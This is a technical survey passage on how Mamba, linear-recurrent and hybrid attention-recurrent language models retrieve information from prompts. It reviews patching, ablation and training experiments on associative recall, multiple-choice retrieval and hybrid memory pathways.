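Wang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on the indirect-object task, with two names per prompt. They replaced the recurrence input in each layer at each position with its value from a prompt with different names. Only replacements at positions immediately after a name changed the answer, as in the larger model.

The two studies' findings on the shift support each other well because they used different models, tasks and interventions, and Wang and colleagues do not cite the earlier study. Both also found that one layer in the last third of the model dominates. However, both models come from the Mamba family and had the same training text, and a quirk of the training code could have caused the unused convolution slot in both. The induction circuit needs to reach only two tokens back, so it fits within the same limit. The later study doesn't test whether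 names can be swapped linearly, whether first and second mentions differ, or whether the dominant layer writes only to the last token.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that the shift isn't an accident of one training run. They trained small Mamba models from scratch to look up values by key. Nine of the ten models that performed the task at better than a negligible level showed the shift. In a sequence such as "A 2 C 3", the first layer's convolution moved the information about A to C, the token after A's value.

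Nobody has explained why Mamba uses the extra step. Storing a pair together isn't a sufficient reason, because the convolution could already combine A and B at B's position. The indirect-object task has no pair to combine, yet layer 39 still delays by one token.

Later work also suggests caution about calling any of these sets of layers *the* circuit. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, Jiang and Zhang used different methods to select two sets of 254 heads, which had only 13 in common. Ablating the second set damaged predictions near the start of the text at least as much as ablating the first. Their experiment concerned boundary tokens, not names, and used heads instead of whole layers. In the original Mamba, where they selected single channels, the effect was more clearly tied to the selected channels. For the indirect-object task, the same two layers appeared in every search,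 which makes an equally good alternative less likely. However, a greedy search that always begins with layer 39 would not find such an alternative. Repeating the search with layer 39 kept patched throughout would show whether the model has another way to carry the names.

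## How recurrent models retrieve from the prompt

To name the indirect object, Mamba has to retrieve a name from the prompt instead of recalling a fact from its weights. Recurrent models are usually worse at this than transformers, even when they store about as many facts. In experiments since 2025, some failures seem to occur because the model's fixed-size state is too small, but others occur when the state has plenty of room.

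### Where small models connect a key with its value

Arora and colleagues trained small models of seven architectures on associative recall. In the example sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the letters are keys, the digits are values and the last "C" is the query, so the answer is 3. The actual prompts contained 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, and the models in the main comparison had two layers.

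They used activation patching to find where each model connects "C" with 3:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the vectors that enter the second layer.
2. Replace the first "C" with another key, so that the query no longer matches any pair.
3. Run the model on this corrupted prompt, but restore one stored vector, at the changed key, its value or the query.
4. Measure the probability of 3.

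When a vector enters the second layer, only the first layer has moved information between tokens. If restoring this vector at the value token brings back the answer, the first layer has copied the key's identity to the value token, and the second layer uses it there. This is induction spread over two layers, as in transformers. If restoring the vector at the query token brings back the answer, the first layer has already retrieved it. If restoring the vector at the key token brings back the answer, the second layer performs the entire retrieval.

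The table gives the average probability of the right answer in models whose vectors have 256 dimensions.

| Architecture | Original prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
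| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, which is attention without the softmax and can run as a recurrence. Like the transformer, it uses induction. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, only restoring the query recovered the answer. These models seemed to connect the key with its value only at the last token, in a single layer. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval. H3 and BaseConv did not learn the task.

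The results for one-layer models are consistent with this explanation. With one layer, Mamba reached 96% accuracy (91% with two layers), while the transformer and Based failed.

However, the vector entering the second layer can't show what happened inside the first. Arora and colleagues patched the output of the convolution in Mamba's first layer and found that the model had usually already shifted the key to the token after its value. The recurrence then retrieved the answer at the query. Mamba therefore also connects the key to its value before using that connection, but it does both in one layer. Arora and colleagues count this as induction too. They patched the convolution's output only in Mamba, so DeltaNet and Hyena may also connect their pairs before the last token.

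Mamba learned the task with a convolution two tokens wide, but failed almost completely with a width of one or with no convolution.

### Pairs at varying distances

In associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, so a convolution can connect them by position alone. Natural text can express the same pairing at different distances, as in "John had chicken" and "John decided to have chicken." Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which the distance varies.

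A random grammar generates each sequence by repeatedly replacing a symbol with a string of others. The last symbol in each string becomes the parent of the rest. Suppose one rule produces "T c a" and another replaces "T" with "e b". The sequence is then "e b c a", where "b" is the parent of "e", and "a" is the parent of both "b" and "c". The query gives a child and the model has to name its parent. For "c" the answer is the next symbol, but for "b" it is two symbols later.

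Mamba matched or outperformed every other architecture on this task, and most architectures used the same mechanism as before. The exception was Mamba without its convolution, which now learned the task and reached 93.4% at 256 dimensions, slightly above Based at 92.2%. Restoring the vector at the value now brought back the answer, so this version had learned two-layer induction.

Mamba can therefore do well on the same task in two different ways, and accuracy alone would not show which one a model uses. The difference matters when the architecture changes. A transformer reduced to one layer cannot do associative recall. Mamba can still do it with one layer, but not without its convolution.

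Induction did not generalise better than the alternative, though. Arora and colleagues held back 20% of the possible query-answer pairs during training and tested the models on them. Accuracy was lower on these pairs in every architecture, falling from 95.6% to 68.1% in the largest transformer. The transformer and Mamba both generalised better than most of the others, despite their different mechanisms.

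### Gather heads and aggregate heads in large models

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied retrieval in large pretrained models. They started with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model must answer with a letter, so it needs to know the right answer and find its letter in the prompt. Mamba models do poorly on MMLU compared with their scores on tests that only require knowledge.

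Bick and colleagues found that models retrieve the answer to a multiple-choice question from the prompt in two steps. A gather head collects the tokens of each option, such as "B. Access Point", at the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads these line breaks and gives the most weight to the one that ends the correct option.

They located these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers numbered from 0, by removing parts of the model:

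1. They removed layers one by one, starting from the last. Scores on knowledge tests declined steadily, but MMLU stayed stable until the removal of one particular layer made it collapse. They kept the smallest model that still did well.
2. In this pruned model, they removed each layer separately and then put it back. MMLU depended heavily on layers 16 and 17.
3. They zeroed each head in these two layers and kept only the ones that mattered.

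With one head left in each of the two layers, the pruned model scored 66.3% on MMLU. Zeroing either head reduced this to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while the score on knowledge tests stayed at 39%.

This result holds only in the pruned model, where nothing can compensate for the missing head. In the full Llama, Bick and colleagues tested recall from a list of 20 keys and values. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Disabling the ten heads most important for such recall reduced MMLU only from 68.1% to 61.9%, but disabling twenty, about 2% of the model's 1,024 heads, reduced it to 38.1%. Knowledge scores fell much less, from 68.5% to 64.8%, so retrieval depends on a small part of the model, though not on a single head.

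Disabling twenty of the same heads also reduced accuracy outside MMLU, from 27.3% to 9.4% on grade-school maths problems. The size of the drop can depend on the question format. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, disabling thirty heads reduced accuracy on a set of science questions from 45.5% to 41.9% in their usual format, but from 76.8% to 43.2% when the same questions appeared in a conversation.

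Zeroing a head shows that the model depends on it, but not what the head does. Bick and colleagues therefore also restricted each remaining head to the connections its supposed role requires. Gather heads could connect tokens only within an option, and aggregate heads could read only the line breaks. They report that pruned versions of Llama, Llamba-8B (a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama) and Falcon-Mamba-7B lost no accuracy under these restrictions relative to the unmodified models. This is hard to reconcile with their report that the four channels kept in Falcon-Mamba preserved only 86% of its score. The restriction is also looser in the two Mamba models, because their convolutions can still carry information over short distances.

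Bick and colleagues conclude that transformers and recurrent models use the same mechanism, and that Arora and colleagues found a contrast because they studied small models on artificial tasks. Arora and colleagues also found two steps in Mamba, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether the steps occur in one layer or two. This may depend on how many tokens the model has to gather. An answer option and its line break often take more than the four tokens that Mamba's convolution covers, so an earlier layer has to gather them.

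### Why aggregation is harder for a recurrent layer

In the implicit attention matrices of the two Mamba models, aggregate heads attend to the correct line breaks but also to the tokens around them. Bick and colleagues suggest that this adds noise and happens because a fixed-size state blurs the boundaries between neighbouring tokens.

The lack of a softmax could also contribute. If the scores for two tokens are 4 and 1, a softmax gives them weights in a ratio of about 20 to 1, while using the scores directly gives 4 to 1. A recurrent head therefore needs a much larger difference in scores to single out one token.

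If each recurrent head aggregates less precisely, a recurrent model should need more of them. In the pruned models, Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, Llamba kept 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba kept 86% with four. Disabling thirty heads reduced Llamba-8B's MMLU score by 4%, compared with 43% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The evidence from other models and benchmarks is less consistent. Disabling ten heads lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llamba's MMLU score by 19%, compared with 12% for the Llama of the same size. On a test of extracting information from web pages, Llamba-8B scored 20.0% with all its heads, compared with 90.8% for Llama, so disabling heads could not lower its score much further.

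Bick and colleagues ran a more direct experiment, replacing recurrent layers with attention. They first trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama and assembled the layers without training them together. The assembled model scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most replacements made little difference or hurt performance, but restoring layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%. Restoring only that layer's most important aggregate head raised it to 44%.

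The imitation of this head was a major weakness, but that doesn't mean a recurrent layer can't do the same job. The finished Llamba-8B has the same architecture and scores 60.7% on MMLU, so training accounts for much of the gap between 33% and Llama's score. Hybrid models, however, do rely on attention for aggregation.

### Storing pairs by hashing

A more detailed account of what the state holds comes from *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, in which Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) describe a minimal circuit for associative recall. It uses one Mamba layer without the gate, the nonlinear functions or the decay:

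1. The model turns each token into a vector with $D$ numbers.
2. A convolution of width two brings the previous token's vector to the current position, so that each value's position also holds its key.
3. The layer compresses the key to $N$ numbers and adds the pair to the state.
4. At the query, it compresses the current token in the same way and uses the result to read the state.
5. The model compares what it has read with the vectors of all tokens and outputs the closest match.

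If $\mathbf{v}_n$ and $\mathbf{k}_n$ are the vectors for the $n$-th value and its compressed key, and $N_f$ is the number of pairs, then the state and what the query $\mathbf{q}$ reads from it are

$$\mathbf{S} = \sum_{n=1}^{N_f} \mathbf{v}_n\mathbf{k}_n^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{S}\mathbf{q} = \sum_{n=1}^{N_f} \mathbf{v}_n\,(\mathbf{k}_n^{\top}\mathbf{q}).$$

The product $\mathbf{k}_n^{\top}\mathbf{q}$ measures how well a stored key matches the query. If all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, this product is 1 for the matching key and 0 for the others, so the layer reads exactly the correct value. Koren and colleagues prove that retrieval is perfect when $D$ and $N$ both equal the vocabulary size $V$, because every token can then have its own direction. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this would require a very large state.

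A compressed version relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that many vectors can be nearly at right angles to each other in far fewer dimensions than there are vectors. Suppose two compressed keys have a dot product of 0.1 instead of 0. A query for the first then returns $\mathbf{v}_1 + 0.1\,\mathbf{v}_2$, which is still closest to $\mathbf{v}_1$. Koren and colleagues compare this with a hash table, which uses a short code computed from a key as the address for its value.

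Each additional pair leaves another small remainder. In the worst case, all the remainders have the same sign, but usually some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of $N_f$. Koren and colleagues use this to prove their main theorem, that the circuit can succeed with high probability if $ND$ grows in proportion to $N_f \log V$. They also prove that no recurrent model with a fixed state can succeed with memory that grows more slowly.

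For a prompt with one query, they predict the probability of success as

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\log V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. With $N = 16$, $D = 64$, 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary, the formula gives 97%. Doubling the number of pairs lowers this to 81%, and so does halving $N$. Doubling the vocabulary only lowers it to 96%.

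The evidence that training produces this circuit is strongest for the simplified model. Its weight matrices can differ between training runs, because a rotation in one matrix can cancel a rotation in the next. Koren and colleagues therefore examined products of matrices, which these rotations don't change. The products showed that the query matches only the token before each stored value, and that the model outputs only the value, as the circuit requires. When they projected the state back onto the vocabulary, the result looked like a table with an entry for each pair in the prompt. Removing the convolution destroyed recall.

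The evidence for the complete Mamba layer comes from accuracy. Trained models followed the predicted curve, but only after Koren and colleagues fitted a constant. In pretrained Mamba-2 models, recall worsened with more pairs and held up best in the model with the largest state. Almost any account based on limited memory would predict both results. One causal test would be to subtract one pair's term from the state of a complete Mamba, add the term for a different value, and check whether the answer changes to that value.

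The circuit also doesn't explain why most of the Mamba models that Arora and colleagues trained move the key to the token that follows its value. With a convolution of width two, that token can receive the value but not the key, so the simplified model can't store pairs that way.

### Separating the parts of a recurrent layer

The scaling law describes the best a layer can do, because Koren and colleagues reported the most successful of several training runs for each size. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preprint on very small models, Boesch and Wee (2026) examined which parts of a layer help it learn recall and how often training succeeds.

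They gave each one-layer model a state of 1,024 numbers and asked it to recall values from 32 pairs. They then added or removed one part at a time:

| Part added | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution in gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Convolution in Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |
| Targeted erasing in RWKV-7, no convolution | 39.0% | 65.3% |
| Targeted erasing in RWKV-7, with convolution | 95.8% | 99.2% |
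| Decay in DeltaNet | 56.1% | 51.8% |

Targeted erasing, which clears what the state holds under one key, helped a lot without a convolution but only slightly with one. The difference for decay was too small to distinguish from chance. A first test with three training runs had suggested a loss of 32 points, which the paper's discussion still cites, but the loss disappeared with twenty runs.

The convolution made the largest difference, although some of that difference came from the training settings. With a better learning rate, gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% without a convolution and 99.9% with one. Mamba-2 without a convolution never exceeded 17.2%. The complete Mamba-2 can also do better than the table shows, because the official version reached 95.5% with a suitable learning rate, well above the result from Boesch and Wee's simplified code.

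Boesch and Wee tested whether the models used the key-value pairs by rearranging the values among the keys and counting how often a model still gave the old answer. The models rarely did, so they had not simply learned to favour certain values.

The next test required a two-layer model to remember fewer pairs, only four, but put a long stretch of irrelevant tokens between them and the query. A transformer solved this perfectly. Gated DeltaNet with a convolution, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 all performed at chance, about 2%, for sequences of 64, 128 and 256 tokens.

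Lack of memory can't explain this, since gated DeltaNet with a convolution could store 32 pairs in the earlier task. Gradual decay is also unlikely, because accuracy was no better on the shortest sequences. Boesch and Wee suggest that the irrelevant tokens overwrite the pairs. During training, the model receives feedback on a single answer at the end of the sequence, which provides very little information about what it should have kept.

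Experiments that changed only the training support this. When the distance between the pairs and the query varied from zero to the maximum, seven of ten models learned the task, and some reached 100% accuracy. When the distance was fixed at its maximum and the models received feedback on several answers, only one of ten learned it. On sequences of 512 tokens, no model succeeded when the distance grew on a fixed schedule, but all six did when it grew only while accuracy stayed high enough.

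Most of these models also read the sequence backwards, so they processed the query before the pairs. Versions that read only from left to right learned the task in five of ten runs, a difference that is not statistically significant. The experiment shows that the architecture can solve the task, but Boesch and Wee infer the overwriting from the effects of training rather than measuring it in the state. In follow-up work on language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, they report that training with varied distances helped again, but that the models performed at chance on symbols not used in that training.

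### Asking the question first

Even a small state should be enough if the model is told in advance what to remember. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this on two pretrained Mamba-2 models, a general one with 8 billion parameters and Codestral-Mamba, a coding model with 7.3 billion. The prompt asks the model to remember a named person's phone number. A long phonebook follows, and the model then has to give the number.

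Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew, even though the model needed to keep only one entry. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the general model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The amount to remember was the same in both versions, so the models seem to have trouble recognising the right entry when they reach it.

Yarden and colleagues tested whether the cause was the step size, which controls both writing and forgetting. They ran each prompt with and without the word "target", then copied step sizes from one run to the other at the ten digits of the correct phone number. Copying them from the run with "target" to the run without it raised accuracy almost to the level of the run with the word. Copying in the other direction removed the word's benefit. Multiplying the original step sizes at these ten tokens by a suitable constant brought accuracy close to 100%,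 while reducing them brought it close to zero.

The layer computes its step size from the current token's vector, so that vector must encode that the entry is relevant. Yarden and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish the right entry from the others. With the mark, the probes succeeded after one or two layers, but without it they took nearly ten layers to reach their best performance. The step sizes began to reflect the difference even later, and reflected it better over roughly ten more layers.

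This delay matters because the important writing happens in the early and middle layers. When Yarden and colleagues copied step sizes into more and more layers, starting from the first, most of the gain came from these layers. Some of them already had vectors that identified the right entry, but their step sizes did not yet respond to it. Copying the whole vectors at the same tokens produced a similar pattern, which suggests that the main problem was the step size rather than another part of the layer.

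### Telling the explanations apart

Limited memory and interference are partly the same problem. In the circuit that Koren and colleagues describe, a state that is too small fails because the remainders of other pairs obscure the right value. A test for lack of memory should therefore check whether the model could do the task by using the same state better. Boesch and Wee found that it could for their four pairs, since different training solved the task without a larger state. With 32 pairs, however, the number of pairs and the size of the state limit accuracy.

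The phonebook experiment shows that the state can hold one phone number, but it doesn't rule out interference from the other entries. A larger step size at the correct entry strengthens that number relative to everything else in the state, regardless of why it was too weak before. Reducing the step sizes at the other entries instead would test whether they were interfering.

Poor writing is also hard to distinguish from poor reading, because a strongly written answer is easier for even an imprecise head to read. Yarden and colleagues have a second piece of evidence for poor writing. They trained linear probes to read the answer from the state in a version of the task with professions instead of phone numbers, and the probes also did worse without the mark. This suggests the state held less usable information about the answer, although a linear probe can miss information stored in another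 form.

Bick and colleagues' evidence for poor reading has the opposite weakness. Replacing a recurrent head with an attention head can help whether the recurrent head was reading the state badly or the state no longer held the answer, because an attention head doesn't use the recurrent state.

Their tasks also differ from the phonebook task. When the query comes last, as in their lists of keys and values, the model can't select the relevant pair as it reads. Writing more selectively would therefore help less, and memory would matter more.

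The phonebook prompts would allow a more direct test of reading. As the model produces the number in the unmarked run, a researcher could patch in only the read weights $C_q$ from the marked run and leave the state unchanged. If this restored the right number, the state must already have contained it.

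## Removing attention or recurrence from hybrid models

A hybrid model combines recurrent layers with some attention layers. A researcher can remove either token mixer (recurrence or attention) from the same trained hybrid, whereas comparing Mamba with a transformer means comparing two networks that differ in many ways. Several developers now release hybrids. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied two of them, Qwen3.5-4B (24 gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers) and Nemotron-H-4B (24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers). Removing attention from such models usually destroys exact retrieval from the prompt, but it is much less certain that attention performs that retrieval alone.

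### Sequential and parallel hybrids

In a sequential hybrid, each layer has one kind of token mixer. Qwen3.5 is sequential and repeats a pattern of three gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. In a parallel hybrid, such as Falcon-H1, every block runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side on the same input and adds both outputs to the residual stream. Leaving out the block's MLP,

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f_{\text{attn}}(h^{(l)}) + f_{\text{rec}}(h^{(l)}).$$

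The two designs allow different removals. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set one of the two terms to zero in Falcon-H1 and left the other term and the MLP in place. In Qwen3.5 they skipped whole layers, so each removal also took out an MLP. They therefore warn against comparing how much damage the removals did in the two models.

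### Retrieval without attention

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) make the strongest claim about hybrids, that "retrieval depends exclusively on self-attention layers". They tested three sequential hybrids: RecurrentGemma-2B (8 of 26 layers are attention), RecurrentGemma-9B (12 of 38) and Jamba-Mini-1.6 (4 of 32). Each model was given up to 4,096 tokens of essays containing one unrelated sentence, about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and had to repeat that sentence.

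In the main test, attention worked normally while the model read the prompt. While it generated the answer, the researchers zeroed the outputs of all but a few heads per attention layer. They kept the heads with the most concentrated attention, measured by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the head's weight on token $t$. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, and a head that spreads it evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10.

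With no attention heads left, all three models scored 0% on retrieval. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, a technique designed to help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. Zani, Michalak and Abreu had already found the same failure in RecurrentGemma-2B in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval in Hybrid Foundation Models* (2025). They also found that a few heads are enough for retrieval, which collapsed at around two heads per layer. Michalak and Abreu put the collapse at one head and attribute the difference to better scoring and prompts.

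In Jamba, retrieval reportedly stayed almost perfect with only five of the 32 attention heads per layer, about 15%. The MMLU score fell by six points, compared with about 42 points when all attention was removed. This fits the earlier finding that a model has to retrieve the letter of the right option to do well on MMLU. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, removing all attention lowered the score by only 6.6 points.

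The 15% figure does not hold for every model. RecurrentGemma-9B got gradually worse as heads were removed, and failed completely when only two of its 16 heads per layer remained. For Jamba, the paper reports the sharp drop at six heads in one passage and at four in another. The method also selects heads again as the model runs, so it does not identify one fixed set that is enough for every prompt. A small set would not be unique to hybrids either. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that only about 3% to 6% of heads in pure transformers retrieve at least a tenth of the requested tokens.

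A score of 0% shows that these models need attention to retrieve the sentence, but they may also need other parts. If a recurrent layer gathers the words of an answer option and an attention head then reads the result, removing either one can reduce accuracy to zero. Michalak and Abreu removed only attention, so they did not test whether retrieval also depends on the recurrent layers.

Removing attention can affect the rest of the model as well as take away a skill. In a separate test on RecurrentGemma-2B, the intact model scored 50.3%. Setting all attention weights to zero while the model read the prompt, but not while it answered, raised the score to 68.8%. Restricting attention to the hidden sentence during the answer raised it to 85.7%, and blocking attention to only that sentence lowered it to 3.7%. The last result is the best evidence that attention retrieves information directly from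 the sentence, because the intervention left the rest of attention working.

### Dropping one of the two memories

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, remove stored information instead of layers. As a hybrid reads a text, its attention layers store a key and a value for every token, which together make up the KV cache. Its recurrent layers update their states. The method, called split-prefill, has three steps:

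1. The model reads a context, such as a small dictionary, and the researcher saves both memories.
2. The researcher discards either the KV cache or the recurrent memory, which includes the inputs stored by the short convolutions.
3. The model reads a question and answers it, with all its layers working normally.

Two of the tasks test exact retrieval, and two test whether the model follows an instruction about how to answer.

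| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Recurrent only | KV only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | Recurrent only | KV only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by key | 100% | 0% | 89% | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Name the item at a list position | 100% | 0% | 98% | 96% | 0% | 83% |
| Answer in a requested language | 97% | 70% | 1% | 94% | 79% | 1% |
| Answer as a given character | 69% | 49% | 14% | 71% | 28% | 6% |

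Exact retrieval from the recurrent state alone was at or near zero in all nine models. The reverse result, that instructions about how to answer depend on the recurrent state, was less uniform. In Falcon-H1-34B, the largest parallel hybrid, the requested language survived 41% of the time with the recurrent state and 25% with the KV cache, but the character survived better with the KV cache. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) concludes that parallel hybrids preserve the distinct properties of each mixer better than sequential ones do. In this experiment, however, the sequential Qwen3.5 models showed the cleaner division between the recurrent state and the KV cache.

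With only its KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B almost never answered in the language it was supposed to use. But when Afendulev and colleagues asked it which language that was, it named the right one, in English, 90% of the time. The KV cache still contained the instruction, so failing a task after a removal does not show that the remaining memory lacks the information.

The recurrent state also retained something about individual words. The model read a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and then had to say whether a particular word was in it. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B said yes to 98% of words that had been in the list, 87% of absent words closely related to it, such as "sleep", and 10% of unrelated words. This looks very much like a fuzzy memory of the text, at least in Qwen3.5-4B, although Michalak and Abreu suggest that recurrent layers in hybrids don't develop even that. Such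 a memory would score zero on a task that requires the exact item.

A zero can also come from a programming error. Many public implementations use a saved recurrent state only when the next input is a single token. If the question is supplied as one block, they start from an empty state without warning, so the experiment tests a model with no context instead of testing the recurrent memory. Afendulev and colleagues check for this by comparing the logits the model produces from the saved state with those it produces from an empty one. In one model, the largest difference was exactly 0 when they supplied the question as a block and 12.1 when they supplied it token by token.

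Even with correct code, the model continues from a full memory of one kind and an empty one of the other, which never occurs in normal use. To avoid this, Afendulev and colleagues gave each model the KV cache from one context and the recurrent state from another. The two contexts assigned different values to the same key and requested different languages. All nine models took the value from the context that supplied the KV cache. They usually used the language requested in the context that supplied the recurrent state, though Qwen3.5-4B did so in every case and Falcon-H1-34B in only about 72% of cases. Because neither memory was empty, an unfamiliar empty state cannot explain the result.

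Even so, the two memories don't correspond neatly to the two kinds of layer, because an attention layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream, to which the recurrent layers below have already contributed. In Qwen3.5, three gated DeltaNet layers precede the first attention layer. Keeping only the KV cache therefore keeps whatever those layers did with the context, including any information they gathered from neighbouring words. The experiment shows which memory supplies the value when the question arrives, but not which layers prepared that value for storage.

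### Damage unrelated to the missing part's job

Borobia and colleagues removed either the attention layers or the recurrent layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B and, as a control, removed the same number of layers at random. The model has 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was 21.0% without the attention layers and 20.6% without six random layers. It was 20.2% without the recurrent layers and 19.9% without 18 random ones. These scores are too low to distinguish the effect of losing attention from general breakdown.

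Perplexity seems to distinguish the two removals better. It rose from 7.6 to 625 without attention and to 268,337 without the recurrent layers. But there are three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, and they include layer 0, which matters a great deal on its own. When five random sets of six layers were removed, the one set containing layer 0 gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, less than the 625 for removing attention. Borobia and colleagues average all five and conclude that removing attention tends to do less damage than removing random layers, but that conclusion depends on the one set that contained layer 0.

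The parallel model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, gives a fairer comparison because each of its 36 blocks contains one attention path and one Mamba-2 path. Its perplexity rose from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without Mamba-2, so recurrence seems to matter more for ordinary text prediction in this model. The test measures the damage to a network trained with both parts, so it doesn't show how well a network trained without one of them would do.

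Small removals can also mislead. In transformers, a few coordinates of one token's vector, often the first token's, can reach values far larger than the rest. These massive activations occur with attention sinks, which are tokens where heads put their spare attention weight. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that in sequential hybrids these values spike just before each attention layer. In one gated DeltaNet hybrid, they tracked a single coordinate to which layer 11, a recurrent layer, wrote a very large value. Attention in layer 12 then used the token with this value as a sink, and layer 12 added a value of the opposite sign that mostly cancelled the spike.

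Su and colleagues then set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero at the input of every attention layer. Across six gated DeltaNet hybrids, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. The losses were concentrated in retrieval. On the hardest test of finding a hidden item in a long text, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 4.3%, while on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%. In two of the models, they also tried zeroing four random coordinates, which had little effect, and replacing the four largest with average values instead of zero, which also harmed retrieval.

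Deleting the spike from the first token's vector nearly eliminated retrieval of an item that appears later. This removed no information about the item, because these models read from left to right and the first token's vector can't contain anything about later tokens. Retrieval probably dropped because attention heads need a sink to work properly. The deletion may also do harm because the later update that cancels the spike may have nothing left to cancel, and so leave a large value of its own.

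A recurrent layer just before an attention layer may be essential to retrieval because it prepares the attention sink, even if it stores nothing about the answer. Removing it would appear to affect retrieval in the same way as removing a layer that stores information about the answer.

Small effects are also hard to interpret, because other components can take over after a removal, as they did for the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Borobia and colleagues found that removing a single late layer usually had little effect on accuracy in either hybrid. Those layers may contribute nothing to benchmark accuracy, or neighbouring layers may compensate for their removal.

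### What training changes

Training can show whether a failure after removal reflects a limit of the architecture. Lee and colleagues restricted how Qwen3.5-4B could carry information from long documents, averaging 84,000 tokens, to questions about them. For the recurrent-only test, they blocked attention from the question to the document. For the attention-only test, they reset the recurrent state between the document and the question. Attention and recurrence both worked normally within the document and within the question.

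The model answered 30.2% of questions correctly with both routes, 20.2% with attention only and 5.1% with recurrence only. With attention only, the model kept 63% of its accuracy with both routes on questions whose answer appears word for word in the document, but only 46% on the others. This suggests that the recurrent route contributes more when the model has to infer an answer than when it can copy one.

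They then fine-tuned the model in several ways:

| Training | Both routes | Attention only | Recurrence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| With extra practice using recurrence only | 38.5% | 23.7% | 22.8% |
| With extra practice using attention only | 35.6% | 28.0% | 11.3% |

The third row shows that this architecture can do better than the original 5.1%. Training may have led the recurrent layers to store more of the document, or the rest of the model to work better when attention can't reach the document. The last row suggests that the second effect contributes, because recurrent-only accuracy more than doubled even though the extra training never used the recurrent route alone. The improvement with both routes open is better evidence that the model learned to use its recurrent memory, because neither route is removed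 in that condition.

In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) avoided the problem of a suddenly damaged network by training a new one after removing attention heads. They ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much zeroing each one hurt retrieval by key. They kept the highest-ranked heads, replaced the others with recurrent heads similar to Mamba-2's, and trained the result to imitate the original model.

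The new model retrieved the right value 13.2% of the time with no attention heads and 99.0% of the time with ten, about 2% of the original model's heads. With ten heads, its average score on retrieval-heavy tasks was 95% of the original model's. This is stronger evidence than the Jamba results that a small set of heads is sufficient for retrieval, because the heads are fixed and the other layers have adapted to them. Without attention, the model still scored 27.7% on a test of extracting information from web pages, compared with 78.6% for the original model, so recurrent layers can learn to do some retrieval when the model is trained without attention heads.

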